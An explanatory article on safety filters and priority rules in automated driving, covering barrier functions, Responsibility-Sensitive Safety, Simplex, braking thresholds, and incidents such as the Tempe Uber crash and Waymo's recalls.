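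The condition limits the controls only if they immediately affect the rate at which h changes. If h were just the gap d, its rate of change would be −v, which pressing the brake does not alter instantly, so the condition would put no limit on the brake command. For such cases, engineers extend the condition to include how quickly that rate changes. Ames and colleagues describe a two-legged robot that has to land each foot on a stepping stone. This requirement applies only at the end of a step, so the designers converted it into one that applies throughout the step, keeping the moving foot inside one circle and outside another so that it lands on the stone. In simulation, the robot crossed stones set at varying distances.

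### When no command meets the condition

If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of the same car, the stopping distance is still 18.75 metres, so h is −3.75 metres and the acceleration limit is 6 × (−0.25 − 1) = −7.5 m/s². The brakes can provide only 6 m/s² of deceleration. The filter's optimisation problem is therefore infeasible, meaning that no available command satisfies it, and the filter returns no answer. It will command full braking only if an engineer has added that instruction. Full braking would keep h at −3.75 metres, and the car would hit the pedestrian at 6.7 m/s instead of 15 m/s.

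In this simple case the condition never requires more than full braking while h is positive, so the problem arises only if the car is already outside the safe set. Ames and colleagues give a general way to get this property. The designer picks a backup manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and defines h as the smallest safety margin the machine would have if it began that manoeuvre now. The backup manoeuvre then always satisfies the condition inside the safe set. The car's h is defined this way, with full braking as the backup. For more complicated machines, the designer may have to compute h by simulating the manoeuvre, which becomes difficult as the number of variables grows.

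When a controller enforces several limits at once, there may be no command that satisfies them all, even if each limit is reasonable by itself. A car may need to brake at 4 m/s² for a cyclist ahead but at no more than 3 m/s² for a lorry close behind. The usual remedy is a slack variable, an amount by which the controller may miss a condition in return for a penalty. Ames and colleagues apply the slack to the condition for reaching the target and keep the safety condition strict. In their cruise-control example, which they tested with small wheeled robots, the set speed is a soft constraint and the time gap to the vehicle ahead is a hard one.

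This ordering is sensible, but it cannot help the car 15 metres from the pedestrian, because giving up the set speed doesn't make the brakes stronger. The filter has to relax the safety condition itself. Suppose the planner requests no braking, and the filter minimises a² + ps², where a is the car's braking, and so its departure from the planner's request, s is the amount by which that braking falls short of 7.5 m/s², and p is the penalty on the shortfall. With p = 1, the filter brakes at 3.75 m/s², and if the car held that rate it would hit the pedestrian at 10.6 m/s. The car brakes at its full 6 m/s² only if p is at least 4. The value of p therefore determines how much the pedestrian's safety counts against the planner's request, though the filter's designers may think of it as a technical setting that keeps the software from failing. If two safety conditions can be relaxed, the ratio of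 their penalties determines the relative priority of the people each one protects.

### Relaxing the rules in order

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, by Wei Xiao and colleagues, describes a controller that turns eight ranked driving rules into barrier conditions. Clearance from pedestrians ranks highest and the minimum speed limit ranks lowest, with lane keeping and smooth driving sharing the second-lowest level. The controller first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest level, then the second-lowest alone, then the lowest two together, and so on upwards until it finds a trajectory. It never relaxes the physical limits of the vehicle. With N levels, it may have to try up to 2^N combinations, but each optimisation takes less than a hundredth of a second.

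The team tested the method in three simulated street scenes. In the first, the car had to pass a moving vehicle, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The required clearances grow with speed, and the car couldn't keep them all at the minimum speed of 3 m/s. The controller relaxed the minimum speed and found a trajectory that met the other seven rules. The trajectory's violation score was 0.539, meaning the car's typical (root-mean-square) shortfall was about 54% of the minimum speed. The second scene had two parked vehicles and two pedestrians, and relaxing the same rule gave a score of 0.646.

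Xiao and colleagues also used the controller to assess trajectories produced elsewhere. It fails a trajectory if it can find a better one under the same rule ranking. In the second scene, a hand-drawn trajectory came slightly too close to a pedestrian, with a violation score of only 0.01, and also broke the lane rule and the rule on clearance from moving vehicles. The controller failed it because it found a path that broke only the lane and minimum-speed rules. In the first scene, it failed a trajectory that broke the same single rule as the controller's own trajectory but had a higher violation score (0.682 against 0.539). The team notes that failing trajectories over slight differences could produce too many failures in practice, and suggests a "provisional pass".

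Once the controller has relaxed several rules, it still minimises a weighted sum of their slacks, with larger weights on more important rules. The order of relaxation determines which rules the car may break, and the weights influence how far it breaks each one.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A barrier function for a stationary obstacle needs only the car's own speed and brakes. In moving traffic, the controller must also make assumptions about what other drivers will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to write those assumptions down. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They observe that no car can rule out every crash, since a car in the middle lane of a full motorway can't stop the cars beside it from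 steering into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the automated car never causes a crash.

The model has five rules. A car should not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly, it should treat right of way as something others give, it should take care where visibility is limited, and it should avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum gap between a car and the one in front is

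d_min = v_r ρ + ½a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst within set limits. The front car brakes as hard as b_max, the rear car accelerates at a_acc until it responds, and it then brakes at only b_min.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) work through an example in which one car follows another, both at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 0.3 g (a_acc) during a response time of half a second, then brakes at 0.6 g (b_min), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The front car brakes at 1 g (b_max). The rear car covers 12.9 metres before it responds and another 59.5 metres while braking. The front car stops in 31.9 metres, so the minimum gap is 40.5 metres,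 or about 1.6 seconds of driving.

When the gap falls below d_min, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". After the response time, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has already stopped, it may not set off. RSS doesn't restrict the planner while the gap is longer, so a car can drive normally right up to the limit, where a barrier function would already be slowing it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. A car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that the model is safe and optimal for driving along a lane. The mathematics of the following rule is therefore solid, and most of the serious criticism concerns its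 assumptions.

### Arguments over the assumptions

The weakest assumption is b_max. The rear car can't inspect the front car's brakes, and better tyres or a collision with a fallen boulder can slow the front car by more than 1 g. Setting b_max to infinity would remove this risk, but the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly. In the example above, the gap would grow from 40.5 to 72.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic and that regulators should set reasonable values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends the same position, arguing that human drivers make such assumptions all the time, and says the parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance" between safety and usefulness.

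This is a fair reply to the demand for absolute safety. It also implies that the numbers in RSS set a priority between safety and traffic flow, much as the weights in a planner's cost function do, though more openly. The engineering body IEEE has since published standard 2846, which lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider. It amended the standard in 2025. Guidance from IEEE (2024) covers how to choose and check values for those assumptions. IEEE's working group warns that following the guidance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

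The car's own braking ability is also uncertain. Koopman and colleagues list overheated or wet brakes, worn tyres, slopes, curves and ice as causes. If the rear car in their example can brake at only 0.3 g, the minimum gap rises to about 100 metres. At 0.05 g, on ice, it is 695 metres. Assuming a braking value that is safe in all conditions would make the car useless on a dry road, but a value suited to dry roads removes the guarantee on ice. Barrier functions have the same weakness. In the earlier case with a 30-metre gap, suppose snow has cut the available braking from 6 to 3 m/s² but the filter still uses the old value. The true stopping distance is 37.5 metres, so the car can no longer stop in time, but the filter calculates a margin of 11.25 metres and commands light braking.

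Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or a steep road with patches of ice. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work. Engineers would prove that the following distance is safe within each region, and the car would choose the region using the weather, the map and other clues. For example, if a ball rolled into the street, the car would switch to a region in which a child is expected to follow. This keeps the proofs simple and leaves all the uncertainty in whether the car has chosen the right region. The proposal is more practical than assuming one worst case for all conditions, but the overall risk then depends on a judgement of probability that the proofs do not cover.

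Koopman and colleagues also found that the distance formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, so it misses collisions that happen before then. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car responds after one second without accelerating and brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car stops after 45 metres and the front car after 50, so the formula requires no gap between them. But the rear car closes in by 4 metres before it slows to the front car's speed, so it crashes if it started less than 4 metres behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max. Koopman and colleagues supply a formula that covers it.

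Other critics question the idea of responsibility. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that once the model includes delays, two cars in a crash may identify different moments when the situation became dangerous, and so reach different conclusions about who failed to respond. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS prescribes safe actions but can't be used to assign responsibility for past events, because it has no explicit account of causal responsibility. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) leaves out the rules on limited visibility and crash avoidance as too vague to formalise.

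In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua (2017), answers early objections to RSS. He denies that it exists to protect manufacturers from liability. Under RSS, a green light does not entitle the car to hit a vehicle that is blocking the junction, and the car may cross a solid line to avoid a crash. It may not cause a second crash to avoid a first, even if the second looks less severe, because it can't know who is inside the other vehicle. Shashua adds that society could choose to permit such trade-offs and that the model could accommodate them.

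Shashua also challenges critics to find a crash in which RSS assigns blame differently from common sense, and reports that 37 scenarios covering 99.4% of the crashes in an American government study all fit the model. This is useful evidence about the rules on blame but weaker evidence about safety, since a crash can fit the model and still happen because someone braked harder than b_max. By 2024, Mobileye was asking for more than RSS alone. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a failure rate no higher than that of human drivers and a published boundary between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

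### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

A filter adjusts the planner's commands, whereas the Simplex arrangement replaces the planner when necessary. Engineers first proposed Simplex for upgrading control software on running systems. It has a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify but that performs modestly, and a switch between them. In a car, the complex controller might be a neural network and the simple one a program that brakes in a straight line.

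The switch checks whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe if the complex one stayed in charge until the next check. If the car is again travelling at 15 m/s, with checks every tenth of a second, and the neural network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car will travel 1.5 metres and reach 15.2 m/s by the next check. It will then need 19.3 metres to stop, so the switch must hand over to the simple controller when the gap is about 20.8 metres. At 30 metres the complex controller stays in charge, although the barrier condition with α = 1 already requires braking. Simplex therefore intervenes later than the barrier condition would require, but with full force, as automatic ground-collision avoidance does in aircraft. Designers usually require some extra margin before the complex controller gets control back, because otherwise the two could alternate several times a second.

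The switch relies on the same quantities as the barrier function, and h can serve as its test. The lexicographic planner of Halder and colleagues triggers its fail-safe manoeuvre with a related test. The verified controller must also suit the vehicle's location. Braking to a stop is easy to verify against obstacles ahead, but that proof does not cover the risk of being hit by a lorry from behind or of stopping on a railway crossing.

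Safety limits are attractive for learned controllers because engineers can verify a few equations instead of millions of network weights. Koopman and colleagues make this case for using RSS as an envelope around driving software that nobody has fully validated. The envelope still depends on perception. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that RSS can't guarantee that a car will avoid hitting a vehicle its sensors have missed.

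Recent work also uses safety models inside learned systems to reduce unnecessary caution. *SafeCast* (2025) does this by building RSS into a network that predicts other road users' movements and estimating their acceleration and braking limits from how they have been driving. However, a driver who has braked gently for the past few seconds has given little evidence of how hard the car can brake in an emergency, which is the value RSS needs. *Feasible Action Space Reduction* suggests using its measure of causal responsibility to train barrier functions that account for how much each road user restricts the others.

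*ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test scenes for driving software, replaces the standard RSS distances with shorter ones based on the physical limits of the vehicles. The standard distances are deliberately conservative and would mark many escapable situations as unsafe. A filter built on them will therefore sometimes overrule a learned driving policy that could have handled the situation safely. Each unnecessary intervention reduces comfort or slows progress, and a sudden one may surprise the driver behind.

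### Safe but stuck

A controller can meet every safety condition by keeping the machine still. Computer scientists distinguish safety (bad things never happen) from liveness (good things eventually happen), and barrier functions guarantee only safety. If the controller puts slack on the progress objective, it can make no progress indefinitely and keep incurring the penalty. The machine is then in deadlock, meaning that it stops short of its goal and never moves again, even though nothing has failed.

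A safety filter can leave a robot stuck short of its goal. In one example, a pillar stands directly between a warehouse robot and its goal, and the planner always requests motion straight towards the goal. The filter selects the permitted command closest to that request. Moving sideways would not make the forward motion any safer at that moment, so the filter only reduces the forward speed, and the robot creeps up to the pillar and stays there. If the robot starts slightly to one side, the request has a small sideways part that carries it around the pillar. With a wide flat wall, the robot still gets stuck, because the sideways part pulls it back to the point on the wall nearest the goal.

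The third scene in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* produced a similar result on a street where one pedestrian had just got out of a parked vehicle and another stood nearby. The controller relaxed the minimum speed rule and found a trajectory in which the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. This broke no other rule and was correct under the ranking. The team judged that stopping might not be desirable, so it also relaxed the lane and comfort rules and obtained a path round the vehicle with a lane violation of just 0.058. That path is worse than stopping under the ranking, because lane keeping outranks minimum speed. The team was relying on an objective that was not among the eight rules, which was to get past the parked vehicle.

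RSS addresses one form of deadlock in its definition of careful driving. A car changing lanes may enter a gap that requires the driver behind to slow down, if that driver has enough time and distance to do so. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the stricter rule that a lane change must never affect anyone else, because in heavy traffic a car following that rule would wait forever for a large enough gap.

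Designers can have the planner choose which side to pass on before the robot reaches the obstacle, or add a sideways push when progress stops. When several robots block one another, a shared convention such as keeping right can resolve the deadlock. These remedies can leave the safety condition intact, but they don't help if the only way forward breaks another rule. Halder and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a red light with an emergency vehicle behind it. The car can let the vehicle through only by deliberately running the light.

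A designer can also set a time limit, after which the controller relaxes a lower-ranked rule or calls a remote operator. If a car must wait 30 seconds behind a stopped delivery van before crossing the centre line, it could delay an ambulance behind the car by those 30 seconds even when the oncoming lane is empty. A shorter limit would reduce the delay, but the car would also enter the oncoming lane more often when the van was about to move off.

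## Perception objectives and the decision to brake

A safety filter can react only to hazards that the perception software reports, and those detections are rarely certain. The system therefore needs a threshold for how confident a detection must be before the vehicle brakes. Choosing that threshold also sets a priority between avoiding collisions and avoiding needless stops.

### The braking threshold

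The comparison of harms behind a detection threshold also applies to braking. Let M be the harm of a missed hazard and F the harm of a needless stop, which covers the delay, the discomfort and the chance that someone hits the car from behind. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, braking is better than carrying on when

p > F/(F + M)

If a missed hazard and a needless stop are equally bad, the car should brake only when the probability of a hazard is above 50%. The threshold drops to 1% if a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a needless stop.

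The formula assumes that braking removes all the harm. If braking removes only a fraction e of it, the threshold becomes F/(F + eM). If M is 99 times F and braking halves the harm, the threshold rises from 1% to only about 2%. A car too close to stop should therefore still brake on quite weak evidence.

The software can also wait for more sensor readings before it acts. Waiting filters out some false alarms, but a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 20 metres each second, so braking then prevents less of the harm. A built-in delay has much the same effect as a higher threshold.

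### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software, with one operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h.

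| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
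| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and usually treated it as stationary at first. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to estimate a direction, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It treated unknown objects as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path, so it was unlikely to slow down for an object it couldn't identify.

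At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner prepared to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's reason for the delay was that false alarms might otherwise trigger unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

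After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. At Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The braking threshold set e to zero unless braking could prevent the crash, so the design treated a crash at 30 km/h as no better than one at 63 km/h. This was a priority error because the software followed the order of priorities it was given, and that order was wrong for a person in the road.

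The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how the rule affected the impact speed. The car was a little over 20 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Braking from that instant at the software's limit of 7 m/s² (0.71 g) would have cut the impact speed to about 30 km/h. However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed more than a second to reach that rate. Removing the delay alone would therefore have left an impact at roughly 50 to 55 km/h. The two limits, which look like settings for a smooth ride, mattered about as much as the delay. Police tests found that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, well above the software's limit.

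For the first 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds, however, the software did not recognise that the woman was about to cross its path, and a better rule for emergencies would not have shortened that delay.

#### The switched-off Volvo system

The XC90 came with Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Whenever Uber's software took control of the car, it switched Volvo's system off. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between the systems when both sent braking commands.

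The NTSB reported simulations of the crash that both companies later ran. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her in 17 of the variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a woman walking in a straight line at a steady speed. The car was also going at about 70 km/h, and the system was designed to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians only at speeds up to 69 km/h.

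Physical tests by other organisations support Volvo's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same car model and a moving dummy that pushed a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

#### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down from six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and prevent the crash.

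Uber's weak oversight contributed to the crash. The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut each car's crew from two people to one. It had no dedicated safety manager, and its software did not account for people crossing mid-block, although its operator training did. The NTSB also listed the woman's drug impairment, her crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's lack of oversight among the contributing factors.

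These failures are separate from the braking rule, but the rule relied on the operator to handle emergencies. The system did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and the NTSB cites research showing that they get worse as failures become rarer. A human backup therefore becomes less reliable as the software improves.

Uber's concern about needless braking was reasonable. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and another vehicle had rear-ended the test car in 25 of them. The records don't show how many of these followed unnecessary braking. The NTSB accepted that a short delay before braking could make technical sense in an experimental system, but concluded that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk to the public.

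Uber removed the delay in stages and let the software brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. It also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. By the same rough estimate, the higher limit would have cut the impact speed at Tempe to between 35 and 40 km/h, even with the late recognition. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing mid-block. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on, and agreed with Volvo on when each system would take priority. It also put a second person back in each car and monitored the driver's attention in real time.

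In Uber's simulation of the new software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. This tested the software only on a case the engineers already knew about. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after the changes, but its cars were by then limited to 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed the software can wait for a much closer and clearer view before it has to decide whether to brake, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at 70 km/h.

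### The value of a utility pole

Software can detect an object correctly and still misjudge how much damage hitting it would cause. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole, but nobody was hurt. Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*, reports that the car was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h) and that the poles stood level with the road with no kerb in front of them.

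Waymo recalled the software in all 672 of its driverless cars. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score". The filing does not explain how the software calculates or uses the score, but a planner needs some such value so that it does not brake for a plastic bag as it would for a child. In the threshold formula, a low score means a low M. If M is 99 times F, the car should avoid an object once the probability that it is there reaches 1%. If the software puts M at a ninth of F, the threshold rises to 90%. If M is zero, the car will drive into an object even when it is certain the object is there, so more accurate detection would not correct the problem.

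Waymo lists three other conditions that had to hold at the same time for the score to cause a collision. The pole had to stand within the road with no hard road edge marked on the map between it and the drivable surface, it had to be in the car's intended path, and there had to be nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. Waymo changed both the map and the software's response to poles. The map correction protects the car only at properly mapped poles, so the software change matters more for newly installed ones.

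### False activation and the US braking standard

The same trade-off now arises in ordinary cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fitted automatic emergency braking to nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) that they sell in the United States. These systems can brake for a hazard that isn't there, which engineers call a false activation. Typical triggers include a steel plate over a trench, which returns a strong radar echo, and vehicles parked close to either side of the lane.

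False activations can easily outnumber real ones because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car meets one emergency every 100,000 kilometres and brakes for nothing once every 25,000. Four in five of its emergency stops are then needless, and its driver may well think the system is broken. The system is still worth having, by the threshold formula, if a missed emergency is more than four times as bad as a needless stop.

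The federal standard FMVSS 127 sets requirements for both kinds of error. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in May 2024 and answered industry objections that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Automatic emergency braking must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the dummy vehicle or pedestrian.

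*FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test equipment maker 4activeSystems, describes the two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate. In the other, it drives between two vehicles that stand outside its path. The limit applies to the deceleration that the automatic system adds.

Two test scenes can expose a serious fault but cannot measure an error that occurs once in tens of thousands of kilometres. The requirements for real hazards are much stricter. Manufacturers asked NHTSA to let a car pass if it avoided contact in, for example, five runs out of seven, and to permit contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA refused both. It also refused to allow a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off.

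The standard does not specify when a car must start braking or how hard, so each manufacturer still sets its own threshold. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, cited tests of three vehicles in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds, or 1.7 metres at 40 km/h. A manufacturer whose cars must avoid contact on every test run will have them brake early enough to cover this variation, which means braking on less certain evidence. The requirement to avoid contact therefore gives manufacturers a much stronger incentive to lower the threshold than the standard's two false activation tests give them to raise it.

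Most manufacturers must comply with FMVSS 127, the automatic emergency braking rule, by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move that deadline to 1 September 2031, and a year later for small manufacturers. The extension is still only a proposal, despite the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, and is open for comment for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. NHTSA is asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explained in April that litigation and a regulatory freeze had already left manufacturers unsure whether the rule would take effect and in what form.

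NHTSA's reasons for the delay are in tension with its position in 2024, when it argued that the requirements were achievable, partly because the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car on every run at 70 km/h had risen from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models. It now says that the technology has progressed less than expected, and that 2025 models still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These findings can both be true, since the 70 km/h results did not cover faster tests. The Alliance raised that objection in 2024, and the newer results support it.

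Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), calls the extension "an unnecessary delay." The group finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. Nearly all new cars already have some form of the technology, so the delay would mainly affect how well it works in the harder tests.

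### Measuring perception by its consequences

Perception teams usually grade a detector by counting its mistakes. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are right, precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that it reports. None of these measures depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a detector misses two of the 100 objects in a street, its recall is 98%, whether the two are parked cars behind the vehicle or children in front of it. Accuracy can be even less informative. If ten images out of 10,000 contain a hazard, a detector that never reports anything is 99.9% accurate.

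Precision and recall can't determine which of two detectors is better, because they don't measure how much worse a missed hazard is than a needless stop. Suppose that among 100 real hazards, detector A finds 99 and raises 396 false alarms, while detector B finds 90 and raises 10. A has a recall of 99% and a precision of 20%, and B scores 90% on both. Let M be the harm from a missed hazard and F the harm from a needless stop caused by a false alarm. If M is 99F, the total harm is 495F for A and 1,000F for B. If M is only 10F, the totals are 406F and 110F. A is better only if M is more than about 43F.

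Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a camera-based detector using the driving that resulted from its output. They placed the detector in a simulated car whose speed was set by a hand-written controller. Under some simplifying assumptions, they designed the controller to break none of the driving rules if it had perfect information, so that they could trace violations to perception. When a wrong detection led to a violation, training pushed the detector towards the correct answer, more strongly for worse violations.

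The first of the four rules scored collisions by the square of the car's speed, and the second scored any shortfall from a following distance based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The other two penalised unnecessary braking and failure to make progress on a clear road, so a detector could not earn a good score by reporting hazards everywhere.

The team compared three versions of the detector, trained with ordinary detection rewards, the driving rules, or both. They trained all three in clear weather and tested them on a different map, in clear weather and in fog. Lower violation scores are better.

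| Training reward | Violations, clear | Violations, fog | Accuracy on objects that matter, clear | Accuracy on other objects, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 105.6 | 479.3 | 54% | 66% |
| Driving rules only | 76.5 | 129.4 | 84% | 58% |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 | 78% | 68% |

The objects that matter are those ahead of the car, in its lane and travelling in the same direction. Training on the rules alone made the detector much better at recognising these and somewhat worse at everything else, as intended. The gain was largest in fog, where the collision score fell from 303.6 to 47.4. In clear weather, combining the two rewards brought almost no improvement, and the collision score was slightly worse than with detection rewards alone (45.7 against 42.8).

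The results are promising but come from a small experiment. Training used 100 simulated drives of ten seconds each, and the team reports totals without any measure of variation between runs. The four rules also have no ranking. The total is a weighted sum of squared speeds, metres and rates of braking, in which the choice of units sets the weights.

A more serious limit is that the controller reacts only to objects in the car's own lane. A detector trained with it would gain little from recognising a person who is still walking across the next lane, which is where the woman in Tempe was for much of the time Uber's software tracked her.

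Engineers can also score a detector by its effect on driving without retraining it. They run the planner twice on the same recorded scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far the two plans differ. On the Tempe recording, a count of detections would give the software some credit, because it detected an object at the woman's position starting 5.6 seconds before impact. Comparing the plans would show the car slowing down for her when the planner is given the true objects, but continuing at 70 km/h when it is given the detected ones. The score depends on the planner, because one that ignores people in the next lane would produce the same plan whether or not the detector found them.

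## Priority errors on the road: school buses, work zones and a dragged pedestrian

Some recent failures by driverless cars were priority errors, which better perception would not have prevented. The cars recognised the hazard but did the wrong thing because another objective counted for too much. An incident is a priority error if the machine had the information it needed, followed the order of priorities its designers gave it, and would have taken the right action on the same information under a different order.

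If a car drives through a barrier it never detected, engineers have to improve its perception, because re-ranking its objectives would not help. If a bug kept the planner from applying a sound ranking, they have to fix the bug. If no available action would have avoided the harm, the ranking at that moment did not cause it. Specification gaming is a separate fault, in which the machine satisfies an objective that fails to capture what its designers wanted.

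Sometimes only part of an incident meets the tests for a priority error. In the Tempe crash, Uber's one-second delay before braking was a priority error, but for most of the preceding seconds the software did not predict that the woman would cross the car's path.

Outsiders usually have to apply the tests to recall filings, which companies send to NHTSA when they decide their vehicles have a safety defect. The companies write these filings themselves, generally in a few pages and without sensor logs or code, and only some are clear enough to support a judgement.

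### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a bus from a side street while children were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

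Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. It traced the fault to features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, according to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then move to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

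These features are reasonable in themselves, since a car should make room for an ambulance. They had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. It began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Cars then began to move off because the software had determined that they were obstructing a bus or another priority vehicle.

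An old ranking of rules can become dangerous even if nobody edits it. For example, a car might have only two rules, one requiring it to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals and the other requiring it to keep out of the bus's way.

| Software's prediction | Keeping out of the way ranks higher | Staying stopped ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| The car is not obstructing the bus | Stays | Stays |
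| The car is obstructing the bus | Moves off | Stays |

As long as the software predicts that the car is clear of the bus, both rankings produce the same behaviour, so driving cannot reveal which one the car has. A new prediction method can expose the difference, which is a good reason to retest the whole system after changing one part of it. Waymo has not published its rules and may use weights or a learned model instead of an explicit ranking, but the same problem can occur with those.

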